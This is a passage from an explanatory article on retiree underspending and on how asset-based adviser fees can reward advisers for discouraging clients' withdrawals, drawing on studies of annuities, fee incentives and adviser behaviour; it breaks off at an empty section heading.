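In the other result, couples aged 65 to 69 with $100,000 to $500,000 in financial assets withdrew 2.7% a year from their tax-deferred accounts if they had $25,000 to $35,000 of lifetime income, and 6.0% if they had more than $50,000. Precautionary savers would behave this way, because they can afford to spend their savings if a pension covers their bills. When EBRI split households by pension, it found the same pattern only among wealthy households.

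Mental accounting is probably one reason retirees keep their savings. In an experiment by Brown and colleagues (2008), the share of people who preferred an annuity rose from 21% to 72% when the researchers described the same products in terms of income instead of accumulated wealth. But the experiment doesn't show how much of retirees' unspent savings is due to mental accounting.

### A $21,000 pension or $300,000 in savings

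Finke's article for Advisor Perspectives offers a way to estimate the behavioral part. If an annuity for a 65-year-old woman pays 7% a year, $300,000 buys her $21,000 a year for life. A pension of $21,000 a year therefore has the same market value as $300,000 in savings, yet Finke says she will spend considerably more if she has the pension.

The claim comes from Blanchett and Finke's earlier paper, *Guaranteed Income* (2024), which followed 725 households that retired between 2001 and 2015. They estimated that a dollar of wealth in guaranteed income led to about twice as much spending as a dollar of investments. However, a retiree with no bias would also spend more from a pension, because it protects her against outliving her money.

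Blanchett and Finke calculated this effect for a 65-year-old couple whose savings are in bonds earning 4%. A couple fairly tolerant of risk would do best by withdrawing 4.9% a year, and a more cautious couple by withdrawing 3.8%. An annuity would pay 6.3%, which is 29% more than the risk-tolerant couple would withdraw and 66% more than the cautious couple would. The actual difference in spending was about 100%.

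For a couple with $300,000, the amounts are:

- With an annuity, they can spend $18,900 a year.
- With bonds and no bias, they would spend $14,700 if they tolerate risk well, or $11,400 if they are cautious.
- If they spend half as much from investments as from an annuity, as the survey data suggest, they spend about $9,450.

The gap between the annuity's income and what the couple spend is $9,450 a year. Longevity insurance explains $4,200 to $7,500 of it, or about 44% to 79%. The remaining $1,950 to $5,250 must come from other factors, including mental accounting, medical costs and bequests. But the calculation assumes that the couple withdraw the same amount every year. If they would cut back after bad returns, they could withdraw more at the start, and more of the gap would need another explanation.

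Laitner, Silverman and Stolyarov (2014) also showed, in *Annuitized Wealth and Post-Retirement Saving*, that the form of a person's wealth can matter without any bias. They modeled rational savers who face health risks that they can't insure. By separating annuitized wealth from other wealth, they could explain why retirees' average wealth often rises and why few retirees buy annuities.

Blanchett and Finke also asked 2,051 adults whether they would feel more comfortable spending on things like vacations with an extra $10,000 a year for life or with an extra $140,000 in savings, the price of such an income. About 59% chose the income. This is weaker evidence of bias than it may seem, because savings can run out during a long life but the income can't.

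According to the Alliance for Lifetime Income's *Withdrawal Behaviors With and Without Explicit Longevity Protection*, a later study by Blanchett covered more than 44,000 annuities and found that owners whose contracts guaranteed an income for life were much more likely to withdraw money. But people who pay for a guaranteed income probably already intend to use it, so the guarantee may not have caused the difference.

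### Simple habits without much fear

Many retirees may never work out how much they could spend. Labotka, Lamas and Murphy (2026), behavioral researchers at Morningstar, asked 670 retired or semiretired people in the United States, Britain and Australia how they decide what to withdraw. All had a retirement account and at least the median investable assets for their country.

Half used only simple methods: withdrawing the required minimum, covering expected expenses, taking only dividends and interest, or consulting an adviser. Almost all (98%) had no plans to change their approach.

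Fear and lack of knowledge did not fully explain these habits. Of the whole sample, 73% weren't worried about running out of money. People with higher financial literacy were only slightly less likely to rely solely on simple methods, which fits with the link Bavafa and colleagues found between financial literacy and slower drawdown. Life expectancy, expected care needs and total assets did not predict who used these methods.

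Labotka and colleagues suggest that many retirees have no reason to do a more complicated calculation because their bills are paid, they feel safe, and they have no new goal that would take more money. This explanation is plausible, but the researchers reached it mainly by ruling out others and did not test it directly.

More importantly, the survey recorded how people choose their withdrawals, not how much they withdraw. A retiree who takes out enough to cover her expenses may be living as she wants. Consulting an adviser also counts as a simple method, even if the adviser uses an elaborate plan. The survey therefore casts doubt on the idea that simple habits come mostly from fear, but it can't show how many people with those habits are underspending.

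### Who pays for the research

Annuity sellers benefit if people believe that retirees are wrongly afraid to spend their savings, because an annuity turns savings into income. Blanchett and Finke published their 2024 and 2025 papers through the Retirement Income Institute, which is part of the Alliance for Lifetime Income, a group that promotes annuities. Both are research fellows at the institute, and Blanchett's employer, Prudential Financial, sells annuities. The 2025 paper later appeared in *Financial Planning Review*, a peer-reviewed journal.

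Companies have used this research commercially. Corebridge Financial, which sells annuities, cites the 2024 paper on a marketing page titled *Getting more enjoyment out of your retirement savings* and urges readers to learn more about annuities. TIAA's *Putting the Is into ERISA* uses Finke's spending analysis in a study of adding TIAA's own annuity to the default investments in workplace retirement plans.

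Asset managers have the opposite interest, since they earn fees on money that clients keep invested. Vanguard employs John Ameriks and supported the data collection for Ameriks and colleagues' study. The study's finding that care needs justify large reserves suits an asset manager. Morningstar's interest is less direct. Its researchers develop tools for advisers and recommend the kind of goal-setting conversations that advisers offer.

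The other main studies of rational motives have fewer commercial ties. Public bodies, including the National Science Foundation and the National Institute on Aging, supported De Nardi and colleagues' 2009 paper. Lockwood also had funding from the National Institute on Aging and declared no relevant financial interests.

Funding is a good reason to check the benchmarks, especially when a result depends on whether retirees "should" withdraw 2%, 4% or 5%. But these interests don't make the findings wrong. Blanchett and Finke used public data, and their own calculation showed how much of the spending gap can be explained without bias.

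### When saving is excessive

The research supports several explanations for why retirees keep their savings. Uncertainty about lifespan and care costs justifies a large part of their slow spending. The wish to leave bequests matters most for the rich, who also have the most to spend. Habit and mental accounting probably contribute too, but nobody has a reliable estimate of how much, and the mix of reasons must vary between retirees.

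The retiree with $1 million who spends only the $20,000 return each year could spend $51,200 a year if she were sure to live exactly 25 years. If she instead sets aside $184,000 for care and plans to make the rest last for 35 years, she can spend about $32,600 a year at a 2% real return. The reserve would cover two years in a private nursing-home room at the $92,000 average annual cost that Ameriks and colleagues cite. If she never needs the care, the reserve goes to her heirs.

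These precautions explain $18,600 of the $31,200 a year that she seemed to be underspending. To judge the remaining $12,600, someone would need to know:

- her health, her likely lifespan, and how much of her spending Social Security and any pension already cover
- what kind of care she would want, whether her family would provide some of it, and whether she would accept Medicaid
- whom she wants to leave money to, how much, and whether she would rather give it while she is alive
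- what insurance or annuities she could buy, and at what price
- what she would do with an extra $12,600 a year, and whether she knows that she could spend it

The last question may be the most revealing. Her saving isn't excessive if she has seen the figures and still prefers to live on $20,000, perhaps because she likes her life as it is and wants her niece to have the rest. But if she would have visited her sister every summer and thought she couldn't afford it, she is saving too much.

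## What a percentage-of-assets fee rewards

An adviser could correct the retiree who wrongly thinks she can't afford to visit her sister. But if the adviser charges a percentage of her assets, her spending on the visits will slightly reduce the adviser's income every year afterward. The fee therefore gives advisers a financial reason not to correct such clients, although this doesn't show that they act on it.

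### The fee on a million dollars

Suppose the adviser charges 1% of the balance at the start of each year. If the retiree with $1 million spends only the return, her balance stays level and she pays $10,000 a year, or $250,000 over 25 years. If she follows the life-cycle model and withdraws $51,200 a year, the fee shrinks with her balance, to about $5,800 in the 13th year and $500 in the last, for a total of about $140,000. The adviser earns about $110,000 more if she spends only the return.

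These totals leave out the fee's effect on the balance. A 1% fee takes half of a 2% real return, so spending the money down over exactly 25 years would give her about $45,400 a year instead of $51,200. If she wanted to keep the million intact, she could spend $10,000 a year, the same amount the adviser would receive.

Each dollar in the account earns the adviser one cent a year for as long as it stays there, so a $50,000 trip at 67 costs the adviser $500 a year in fees. If the retiree would otherwise have taken the same trip at 77, the adviser loses about $5,000 in all, which means the fee rewards delay even when she ends up spending the same amount. If she would otherwise have left the money alone until she died at 92, the loss is $12,500, before any investment growth.

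A loss of $500 a year is small compared with the $10,000 a year that the adviser would lose if the client left. If opposing the trip raised the chance of her leaving by more than 5 percentage points, the adviser would expect to earn more by encouraging it. The risk of losing a client therefore protects clients who know what they want to spend money on. It does much less for a thrifty client who never asks, because the adviser risks little by not raising the subject.

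Small losses in fees from each client can also add up across a practice. White Coat Investor's *In Defense of AUM Fees* (AUM stands for assets under management) gives the example of a solo adviser whose 75 client families have an average of $1 million each. At 1%, the adviser takes in $750,000 a year and keeps $500,000 after overhead. If all 75 families began the 25-year spending plan on the same day, revenue after 12 years would be about $436,000 and profit about $186,000. Real clients retire at different times and new ones arrive, so no adviser would see exactly this decline. But an adviser whose clients spend their savings rather than preserve them has to keep finding new clients to maintain revenue.

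The incentive is weaker when the rate falls as the account grows. In another of White Coat Investor's examples, a client pays 1% on the first million, 0.9% on the second and 0.8% on the third. The annual fee on $3 million is $27,000, but a $50,000 withdrawal reduces it by only $400, because the withdrawn money was charged at the lowest rate.

### Decisions that change the fee

CFP Board, the body that certifies financial planners in the United States, lists common conflicts of interest in its *Conflicts of Interest FAQs* (2025). One is maintaining assets under management instead of "paying off debt, beginning decumulation or using funds for other purposes".

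Bert Whitehead, an adviser who favors flat fees, gives a longer list in InvestmentNews' *There are conflicts inherent in assets-under-management pricing* (2011). It includes buying a larger home, investing in real estate, buying an annuity, and making large gifts to children or charity. With a 1% fee, typical decisions have these effects:

| Decision | Change in the adviser's yearly fee | Change in the client's wealth |
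|---|---|---|
| Take a $50,000 trip | −$500 | Falls by $50,000 |
| Give $100,000 to a daughter | −$1,000 | Falls by $100,000 |
| Pay off a $200,000 mortgage | −$2,000 | None |
| Buy a $300,000 annuity outside the account | −$3,000 | Savings become income |
| Move $400,000 from a workplace plan into the account | +$4,000 | None |

The trip and the gift reduce the client's wealth, so an adviser who discouraged them without good reason would be showing accumulation bias. Paying off the mortgage or moving the workplace plan only changes where her wealth is. An adviser who gives bad advice on either of these is trying to keep or gather assets to manage, which is a different fault, although the same fee rewards it.

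If the client keeps her mortgage, the adviser keeps $2,000 a year in fees whatever the loan's interest rate, but the rate can matter a good deal to her. If the loan costs 6% and the bonds she would sell to repay it yield 4%, keeping both costs her $4,000 a year before tax. If the loan costs 3%, the advice to keep the mortgage would be sound, and she might also want the money within reach in case she needs care.

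A retiree who wants her daughter to have $100,000 can give it now or leave it at death. If she leaves it at death 20 years from now, her adviser collects about $20,000 more in fees, and her daughter may be 60 when she gets the money.

A rollover, which moves a workplace plan into an individual account, is the only decision in the table that raises the fee. It can be good advice if the old plan is expensive or awkward to withdraw from. But it also gives the adviser a reason to discourage later withdrawals from money that previously earned the adviser nothing. CFP Board's *Guide to Managing Material Conflicts of Interest* (2022) says conflicts over rollovers and debt are hard to remove by equalizing the adviser's pay, since one of the options usually pays the adviser little or nothing.

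In InvestmentNews' *Mitigating the 3 common conflicts of AUM fiduciaries* (2020), Jamie Hopkins, then director of retirement research at the advisory firm Carson Group, called advisers' avoidance of annuities "annuicide." Hopkins attributed it not only to the fees they would lose but also to many of these advisers' limited knowledge of insurance and to compliance rules that complicate selling it. Some newer annuities let advisers keep charging a percentage fee on the contract, which removes much of the financial reason to avoid them.

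### Underspending as a fiduciary problem

In a 2024 Advisor Perspectives article, Michael Finke argued that unspent savings are a fiduciary problem that the profession ignores. Advisers and regulators debate whether fees or commissions serve clients better, but he thinks clients probably lose far more from underspending than from a poor choice between the two. He gives no estimate of either loss.

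Finke borrows a pie chart from the economist William Sharpe that divides a retiree's savings into spending, bequests and fees. As much as possible of the money a retiree has set aside for her own lifestyle should go to spending. But the 4% rule leaves money unspent when markets do well, and the adviser keeps collecting a fee on it.

Suppose the retiree with $1 million withdraws $40,000 a year for 30 years, her portfolio earns 5% a year after inflation, and her adviser takes 1% a year, so her balance stays at $1 million. At a 5% discount rate, the present value of her spending is $615,000, the adviser's fees are worth $154,000, and her heirs' inheritance is worth $231,000. Because her spending is fixed, any returns beyond what she needs to fund it benefit only the adviser and the heirs. If returns had been just high enough to make the money last 30 years, she would still have spent $40,000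 a year, but the adviser would have collected a total of about $164,000 instead of $300,000, and her heirs would have received nothing.

Finke then asks which adviser with an asset-based fee would fight a client's thrifty instincts "when they'd get paid less for their troubles". He has in mind an adviser who sees the habit and doesn't question it. This omission is hard to detect because the client is content and the file contains no bad advice.

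His argument is strongest for clients who, when asked, say they would rather spend the money or give it away now. It is weaker for the retirees Lockwood describes, who are glad for their heirs to have whatever is left. These retirees place some value on part of the heirs' $231,000, so an adviser who pushed them to spend it would serve them badly.

### One commission or thirty years of fees

How advisers are paid can determine whether they gain or lose income by recommending an annuity. An adviser who earns a 6% commission makes $18,000 at once by selling a $300,000 annuity, while one who charges 1% of assets a year gives up $3,000 a year by recommending the same contract.

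*Lifetime Income Guarantees Aren't Free* (Blanchett and Finke, 2022) compares the cost to a client of a 6% commission and a 1% yearly fee over a whole retirement. It calculates the one-time charge at the start that would leave a retiree with the same income and final balance as the yearly fee. With $100,000 in starting savings and a range of withdrawals, investment returns and retirement lengths, that charge was between 7.6% and 19.3% of starting savings, so the yearly fee cost more than the commission in every case tested.

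With a 6% return and a 30-year retirement, the charge depended on yearly withdrawals as follows:

- At $5,000 a year, it was 13.8%.
- At $6,000 a year, it was 11.3%.
- At $7,000 a year, it was 9.2%.

On $1 million, an adviser would therefore lose about $25,000 in present value if the client withdrew $60,000 a year instead of $50,000. The withdrawals in these examples don't rise with inflation.

The 13.8% figure is for a retiree who never spends any of her original savings. Her account earns $6,000 a year, of which $1,000 goes to the adviser and $5,000 to her, so the balance stays at $100,000. The 9.2% figure is for withdrawals of $7,000 a year, which empty the account after about 26 years. Part of the reduction in fees comes from her having no money left to charge fees on.

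The comparison also covers only the adviser's pay. In Blanchett and Finke's simulations, the annuity buyer pays another 1.5% of the contract's value each year for the income guarantee. They object to calling this a fee, because the insurer keeps paying the retiree after her account is empty, which no investment manager does. The distinction is fair, but the premium still reduces her balance. The adviser who charges 1% a year also owes her continuing service, while one who has already earned a commission has little financial reason to come back. The institute behind the brief and their later papers promotes annuities, so it has an interest in stressing the cost of the alternative.

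### Paying for what can be measured

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, study workers who have several duties when the employer can measure only some of them. They begin with proposals to pay teachers according to students' test scores. Critics feared that teachers would drill students for the tests and neglect curiosity and writing. For an adviser, the client's account balance is like the test score, because it is easier to measure than whether her money supports the life she wants.

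In one of their models, a contractor divides working time between a task that the customer can measure and one that the customer can't. With an adviser in the contractor's place, the client pays

pay = β + α × (measured result)

where β is a fixed amount and α is the reward for each unit of the measured result. The adviser cares only about total hours worked, and is willing to work some hours without extra reward. The measured task is useful, but the client gets nothing of value if the adviser neglects the unmeasured one entirely.

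Under these assumptions, Holmstrom and Milgrom prove that α should be zero. With fixed pay, the adviser is indifferent about how to divide the hours and will follow the client's wishes. If α is positive, moving an hour to the measured task raises the adviser's pay without adding work, so the adviser spends no time on the unmeasured task. If α is negative, the adviser neglects the measured task, which the client also values.

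The result is this extreme because the adviser can swap hours between the tasks so easily. In a more general version, when the client can measure one task exactly, the best reward is

α = Bₘ − Bᵤ × (Cₘᵤ / Cᵤᵤ)

Bₘ and Bᵤ are the benefits to the client of a little more effort on the measured and unmeasured tasks. Cᵤᵤ is how quickly the unmeasured task becomes more burdensome as the adviser does more of it, and Cₘᵤ is how much work on the measured task adds to that burden. If the tasks compete for the adviser's time, Cₘᵤ is positive and the reward should be smaller than Bₘ. If work on one makes the other easier, Cₘᵤ is negative and the reward should be larger.

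So the model isn't an argument against asset-based fees in general. For a 45-year-old who is still saving, building up the portfolio is largely the same as preparing for a good retirement. For a retiree, though, the conflict is more direct than in the model. Good advice about spending takes time away from managing the portfolio and also reduces the balance that determines the fee, so even an adviser with unlimited time would lose money by giving it.

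Holmstrom and Milgrom also consider workers who own the equipment they use. Such a worker gains from preserving the equipment's value and "may use the asset too cautiously". Their remedy is to reward the worker more strongly for output. An adviser who charges an asset-based fee doesn't own the client's savings, but has a similar interest in preserving them and usually isn't rewarded for the spending they make possible.

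The case for fixed pay assumes that the adviser will do some useful work without a further reward, as a teacher who likes teaching or a planner who likes clients would. Someone who does as little as possible would do no better work for a flat fee, and might do worse.

### The case for the fee

In the 1990s, reformers saw asset-based pay as a way to correct the faults of commissions. The SEC's chairman asked a committee that included Warren Buffett and the head of Merrill Lynch to review how brokerage firms paid their brokers. The Committee on Compensation Practices (1995) observed that the best advice is often to "do nothing", for which a broker on commission earns nothing. It listed among the industry's best practices basing part of a broker's pay on client assets, since this reduces the temptation to trade needlessly.

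That remains a good argument against paying advisers for trades. But a retiree who underspends is already doing nothing with her savings, and she needs an adviser who has a reason to suggest a change.

The more familiar defense, made by the Investment Adviser Association, is that the fee aligns the adviser's interests with the client's. ThinkAdvisor's *Are Flat Fees Really Better for Clients—or for Advisors?* (2015) agrees, but concedes that the fee creates conflicts over mortgages and direct investments in businesses, which it says clients can easily see and understand.

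The alignment is real, though incomplete. Over a year, an account changes by

change in balance = investment returns + deposits − withdrawals

With a 1% fee, a 5% return on $1 million adds $50,000 to the balance and $500 to the next year's fee. An adviser who persuades the client to cancel a $50,000 trip, or to move $50,000 in from another account, also adds $500 to the fee. Advisers have little control over the market, which Whitehead says can cut their revenue in half even as their workload grows. They probably have more influence over withdrawals and deposits.

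People also disagree about whether the fee encourages too much risk. ThinkAdvisor's *Charging AUM fees does not conflict with financial planning* (2014) quotes Jim Schwartz, a retired planner, who argues that a client who needs an 8% return may be better off not chasing 15%, though the adviser's fee would then grow more slowly. The columnist replies that advisers want steady revenue and so prefer less volatile portfolios. Either could be right about a particular adviser. The incentive to take risk is much clearer when the adviser charges more for stocks than for bonds. At the rates Whitehead mentions, 1.5% for stocks and 0.5% for bonds, moving $100,000 from bonds to stocks immediately raises the fee by $1,000 a year.

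The columnist also says that clients who don't sell in a downturn haven't lost anything, while their adviser has. That may be reasonable for someone who is still working and can wait. A retiree who lives on her portfolio may have to sell some of it at low prices, and her loss is then far larger than the adviser's.

For retirees, the best argument for the fee may be that it discourages overspending. If the retiree with $1 million withdrew $80,000 a year, she would run out in less than 15 years at a 2% real return, and the adviser's income from her would end as well. If she might live to 95, both of them have an interest in avoiding this. But the adviser still earns more when she spends less, even if she is already spending too little. The fee therefore works against retirees who have more than they need, who are also the clients advisers most want.

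White Coat Investor argues that the main problem with asset-based fees is usually their size. A 1% fee may be fair on $300,000 but is too much on $3 million, because the larger account takes about the same work to manage. A very large account can justify a higher price, since mistakes and the adviser's liability insurance both cost more. The article also defends ongoing management for people who won't carry out advice themselves and may return to a planner 18 months later with their money still in cash.

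These are good reasons for some clients to pay more than others, but they don't require a percentage fee on every dollar. White Coat Investor suggests a flat $12,000 a year for accounts up to $8 million and a small percentage above that. Under this schedule, the $50,000 trip would cost the adviser nothing unless the client's account exceeded $8 million. A lower percentage fee would also reduce the adviser's loss proportionally. At the 0.35% the article gives for Vanguard's advisory service, the trip would cost the adviser $175 a year.

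### Commissions, hourly fees and flat fees

Every way of paying an adviser creates conflicts of interest, according to the CFP Board guide, but different payment methods encourage different advice. The last column of this table draws on the chart in CFP Board's FAQs.

| How the adviser charges | If the client takes a $50,000 trip | If the client buys a $300,000 annuity | Other temptations |
|---|---|---|---|
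| 1% of assets | Loses $500 a year | Loses $3,000 a year | Collecting the fee while doing little work |
| Commission | May earn something if she sells investments to pay for it | Earns about $18,000 once, at 6% | Trading too often; recommending products that pay more |
| Hourly fee | Earns only for time spent on the question | Earns only for time spent on the question | Working more hours than necessary |
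| Flat yearly fee | No change | No change | Overcharging; adding services the client doesn't need |

A commission can reward an adviser when a client spends, but only incidentally, because the adviser earns the same whether the client sells her bonds to visit her sister or to buy another fund she doesn't need. A large commission on an annuity could also lead an adviser to sell one to a retiree who should keep her savings available for medical bills. Still, some investors who rarely trade would pay less in commissions than in yearly fees, as defenders of commissions told the 1995 committee.

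Hourly fees remove the incentive to keep money in the account, but may discourage a client from asking a question that she isn't sure is worth the price. With a flat yearly fee, she can ask as often as she likes. CFP Board worries that the adviser will do unnecessary work to justify the fee, though the adviser could also do less work for the same money. An adviser on a flat fee has no financial reason to discourage the visits to her sister or to suggest them, so a client who never mentions her sister depends on the adviser to ask what she would like to do with her money.

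## Whether advisers act on the incentive

No published study appears to have compared the withdrawals of similar retirees whose advisers charge in different ways. Without that comparison, researchers can't tell whether a retiree whose adviser charges 1% of assets spends less than she would with a flat-fee adviser, or how much less.

The closest research is on other decisions that advisers influence, such as how much of a portfolio to keep in stocks and whether to buy an annuity. It provides good evidence that advisers change what their clients do, and some evidence that advisers' pay changes their advice, but none of it isolates the effect of that pay on clients' spending.

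### What a direct test would need

Suppose a survey found that clients of advisers with asset-based fees withdraw 3% of their savings a year, while clients of flat-fee advisers withdraw 4%. The advisers in the first group might be discouraging withdrawals to protect their income. They might also believe that 3% is wise and give the same advice if they charged a flat fee. Or they might have no influence, and the difference might exist because cautious people who don't plan to spend their savings are the ones who hire someone to manage a portfolio.

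These explanations predict different results in situations that researchers could observe:

| Explanation | If the adviser switches to a flat fee | If the client has to change adviser | How the adviser spends in retirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deliberate steering | Clients start to spend more | Spending changes if the new adviser charges differently | More freely than clients did |
| Sincere belief | No change | Spending changes if the new adviser has different views | About as slowly as clients did |
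| Selection of cautious clients | No change | No change | No prediction |

The best test of whether advisers act on the incentive would be a firm that moves all its clients from asset-based to flat fees on the same day, since the advisers and clients would be the same before and after. Records of fund redemptions are less useful because they show money leaving a fund, but not whether the investor spent it or reinvested it.

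More than one explanation can be true, and the fee could affect advice even if every adviser is sincere. A firm that depends on asset-based fees has reasons to hire people who enjoy managing portfolios, train them mostly in investing, and promote those whose clients keep the most money with the firm. Its advisers may come to believe that clients should spend slowly without thinking about what a withdrawal costs them as advisers. They would then keep giving the same advice after the firm changed its fee, and the test would wrongly suggest that the fee had never affected their advice.

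### Advisers and risk in Canada

*Financial Advisors and Retirees' Risk-Taking* (Cole, Meeuwis and colleagues, 2025) provides the most detailed recent evidence on advised retirees. It covers 37,208 clients of two Canadian mutual fund dealers between 1999 and 2012. All of them had a Registered Retirement Income Fund, a tax-deferred account from which Canadians must withdraw a minimum amount each year. Their average age was 74, and they had an average of about C$119,000 with the dealer, with a median of C$66,000.

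These retirees kept 60% to 70% of their money in stocks at most ages. The researchers estimate that the share fell from about 70% at age 65 to 55% at 85. Canada's largest family of target-date funds, which reduce their stock holdings as the investor ages, held about 30 percentage points less in stocks for investors aged 65. In a separate survey of Canadian households, retirees who paid for advice had 49% of their portfolios in stocks, compared with 29% for those who received free advice and 24% for those with no adviser.

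Cole and colleagues then found that the year and the client's age, income, net worth, financial knowledge and province explained 7% of the variation in stock share between clients. Adding the adviser's identity raised this to 36%.

Clients who are comfortable with risk may choose advisers who are too, which would produce the same pattern even if advisers had no influence. To check this, the researchers studied clients who had to change adviser because theirs had died, retired or left the business. In this group, client characteristics explained 11% of the variation, and adding the adviser's identity raised the figure to 46%. Adding a separate term for each client raised it to 70%, so clients' own preferences matter too. The group is small, with about 3,100 yearly observations against 103,500 in the main analysis, but it provides good evidence that selection doesn't explain everything and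 that advisers can change how much risk a retiree takes.

### Why the advisers recommended stocks

Stock funds usually pay advisers more than bond funds, so the advisers had a financial reason to recommend stock funds. Cole and colleagues think sincere belief better explains the recommendations, mainly because retired advisers between 65 and 85 held about the same share of stocks in their own accounts as clients of the same age. These advisers no longer had clients to impress or fees to gain.

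Cole and colleagues also found that a client's stock share rose by about half a percentage point for each additional year with the same adviser. Long-standing clients were less likely to buy stocks after a good quarter or sell them after a bad one. The researchers see the advisers as "money doctors", a term from earlier research for advisers who give nervous investors the confidence to take risks.

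Their evidence on fees is less convincing. They report that clients' percentage fees fell slightly as the relationship grew longer, once they held the share of stocks constant. But an adviser who wanted to earn more would do it by moving clients into stocks, and this adjustment removes that effect. In their data, a portfolio entirely in stocks cost about 0.77 percentage points a year more than one with none. Without the adjustment, fees rose by only about 0.03 percentage points over ten years, which is too little to suggest that advisers were gradually exploiting clients' trust.

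Cole and colleagues also estimate that advice could be worth up to 1.5% of assets a year to clients, including the relief of no longer expecting stocks to do badly. When they judge the advice only by how stocks have actually performed, its value falls to 0.6% a year. That is half of the extra cost, since advised clients paid about 1.2% a year more than they would have for target-date funds. The model counts the benefit of taking more risk but leaves out other help that advisers give, such as financial planning.

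### From risk to withdrawals

We can't tell from this whether the advisers discouraged spending. The dealers' records include withdrawals, which averaged C$684 a month from the retirement income accounts, but Cole and colleagues don't compare withdrawals across advisers. They also have no comparison group of clients with flat-fee advisers.

Researchers could, however, apply the same method to spending. If a client's withdrawals moved toward those of her new adviser's other clients after her old adviser died or retired, that would show that advisers influence spending. If her withdrawals stayed the same, selection would more likely explain any differences in withdrawals between advisers' clients. The records also cover advisers' own accounts, so researchers could check whether retired advisers draw down their savings as slowly as their clients do.

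Researchers would need to measure withdrawals rather than balances, because balances also depend on investment returns, and advised retirees hold more in stocks. Cole and colleagues assume that stocks return 5.7 percentage points a year more than bonds. A portfolio with 62% in stocks, the average among these clients, would then earn about 2.2 points a year more than one with 24%, or about 1 point more after the higher fees. Advised retirees could therefore keep more of their savings than other retirees while spending just as much.

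### Beliefs that are sincere and wrong

Advisers may give bad advice even when they follow it themselves. Linnainmaa, Melzer and Previtero studied a large sample of Canadian advisers in *The Misguided Beliefs of Financial Advisors* (2021). According to Aubry and Yin's summary in *What Stock Allocations Do Advisors Recommend* (2025), the advisers traded often, chased recent returns, diversified too little and preferred expensive, actively managed funds, both for their clients and for themselves. Their returns were similar to their clients', and they kept investing this way after leaving the industry.

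The advisers were paying high fees themselves, so this is hard to explain as steering. But their beliefs still benefit fund companies, which earn more from expensive funds, because an adviser who sincerely likes those funds will sell them more easily than one who has doubts. Training may teach people these beliefs, or people who already hold them may be more likely to become advisers and stay in the job. Either could explain why a retired adviser still owns expensive funds.

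The same could be true of spending. A planner who learned the 4% rule in training may keep recommending it because no client who followed it has run out of money. FA Magazine (2025) reports that only 8.5% of advisers named healthcare as their retired clients' top concern, while half said unexpected health costs were among the biggest threats their clients had faced. An adviser who has seen several clients pay for years in a nursing home has an honest reason to urge caution, and De Nardi and colleagues' work on medical costs suggests the caution is often justified. But the same adviser may also urge caution on a client with good insurance and far more money than she needs.

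### When advice follows pay

Research on commissions gives clearer evidence that money affects advice. Egan, Ge and Tang (2022), in *Conflicting Interests and the Effect of Fiduciary Duty*, studied variable annuities, insurance contracts whose value depends on the investments inside them. Insurers usually pay brokers higher commissions on more expensive contracts, so brokers' interests often conflict with investors'. Sales were four times as sensitive to brokers' interests as to investors'.

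In 2016, the US Department of Labor proposed holding these brokers to a fiduciary standard. Egan and colleagues found that after the proposal, sales of high-expense annuities fell by 52%, and annuity sales in general became more sensitive to cost. They estimate that investors were better off overall.

The fall in sales of expensive annuities after the rule was proposed is difficult to reconcile with brokers having sold them only because they sincerely thought them best. A proposed rule should not have changed that opinion so quickly. Part of the fall may have come from brokers who kept their opinion but stopped selling the contracts for fear of lawsuits, or from insurers changing what they offered.

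Mullainathan, Noeth and Schoar tested advice more directly in *The Market for Financial Advice* (2012) by sending trained people to advisers, posing as clients with different portfolios. The advisers tended to encourage them to chase recent returns, and recommended actively managed funds with higher fees even to those who already had cheap, well-diversified portfolios. Because the researchers chose the portfolios and sent the visitors, the result can't be due to the kind of clients the advisers usually have. But it could be that the advisers sincerely believed in their recommendations, since Linnainmaa and colleagues found that advisers buy the same kinds of funds for themselves.

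Both studies concern what clients buy. Advisers on commission earn money from sales, which can make them too eager to move clients' money, whereas asset-based fees reward them for leaving it where it is.

Research for Canada's securities regulators comes somewhat closer to asset-based fees because it includes trailing commissions, which a fund company pays an adviser every year for as long as the client holds the fund. According to Investment Executive, three academics used ten years of data from 43 fund companies and found that funds with better past performance attracted more sales, but that this effect was much weaker when companies paid sales and trailing commissions.

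So a payment that continues while the client stays invested can affect advice. Trailing commissions may differ between funds, which gives an adviser a reason to favor the funds that pay more, but an adviser who charges 1% of the whole account earns the same from every fund in it and loses income only when money leaves. The Canadian research measured fund sales, so it doesn't show whether advisers also discouraged clients from withdrawing money to spend.

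### Four hundred advisers and one imaginary couple

Aubry and Yin are among the few researchers to compare American advisers by how much of their pay comes from asset-based fees. In a mid-2024 survey, 400 advisers said how they would invest the savings of an imaginary retired couple. Both spouses are 65 and healthy. Together they have $350,000 to invest, a $500,000 house, $2,000 a month from Social Security and a moderate tolerance for risk. They want to spend $4,500 a month and leave no inheritance.

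The advisers recommended 48% in stocks on average, but their answers varied widely. Advisers who earned more of their pay from asset-based fees recommended more stocks. The estimate implies that an adviser with only asset-based pay would recommend about 15 percentage points more than one with none, though the true figure could plausibly be from 5 to 25. Advisers who earned more from these fees also reduced stocks by less for an otherwise identical couple with low risk tolerance.

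The returns the advisers said they expected from stocks over safer assets, and how risky they said stocks were, barely predicted what they recommended. This fits poorly with Cole and colleagues' view that advisers recommend stocks because they believe in them. But one or two survey questions may measure beliefs badly. Advisers also choose where to work, so those who like stocks may prefer firms that charge a percentage of assets.

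Deliberately steering clients toward stocks would also earn an adviser little extra. Raising the share of the couple's savings in stocks by 15 percentage points moves about $51,000. If stocks return 5.7 points more than bonds, this adds about $2,900 a year to expected growth, and about $29 to the next year's fee at 1%.

A simpler possibility is that part of the difference Aubry and Yin found reflects annuities rather than a taste for risk. The advisers had to divide the couple's savings among stocks, bonds, cash, annuities and several other investments, so an adviser on commission might recommend an annuity and have less left to put in stocks. If the same $51,000 went into an annuity outside the account, an adviser with a 1% fee would lose about $510 a year, far more than the $29 at stake in the choice between stocks and bonds. The survey recorded the share that each adviser would put in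 annuities, so the same data could test this explanation.

The pay effect isn't necessarily bad for clients either. Investors of similar age with average risk tolerance wanted only 39% in stocks. Aubry and Yin think the advisers' 48% would serve many of them better, since it matches the share in a standard target-date index for retirees. Clients also often ignore such advice. Two-thirds of investors who had worked with an adviser said it had not changed their appetite for risk.

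The survey was a missed opportunity to study advice about spending. The couple want $2,500 a month more than Social Security provides, or $30,000 a year, 8.6% of their savings. At a 2% real return, their money would run out in a little over 13 years, when they are 78. The advisers had to say how to invest for this plan but could not object to it in their answers. A second couple with the same savings and much lower spending would have been a useful comparison. Aubry and Yin could then have asked advisers how much each couple should spend and checked whether the answers varied with the advisers' pay.

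### How often advisers recommend annuities

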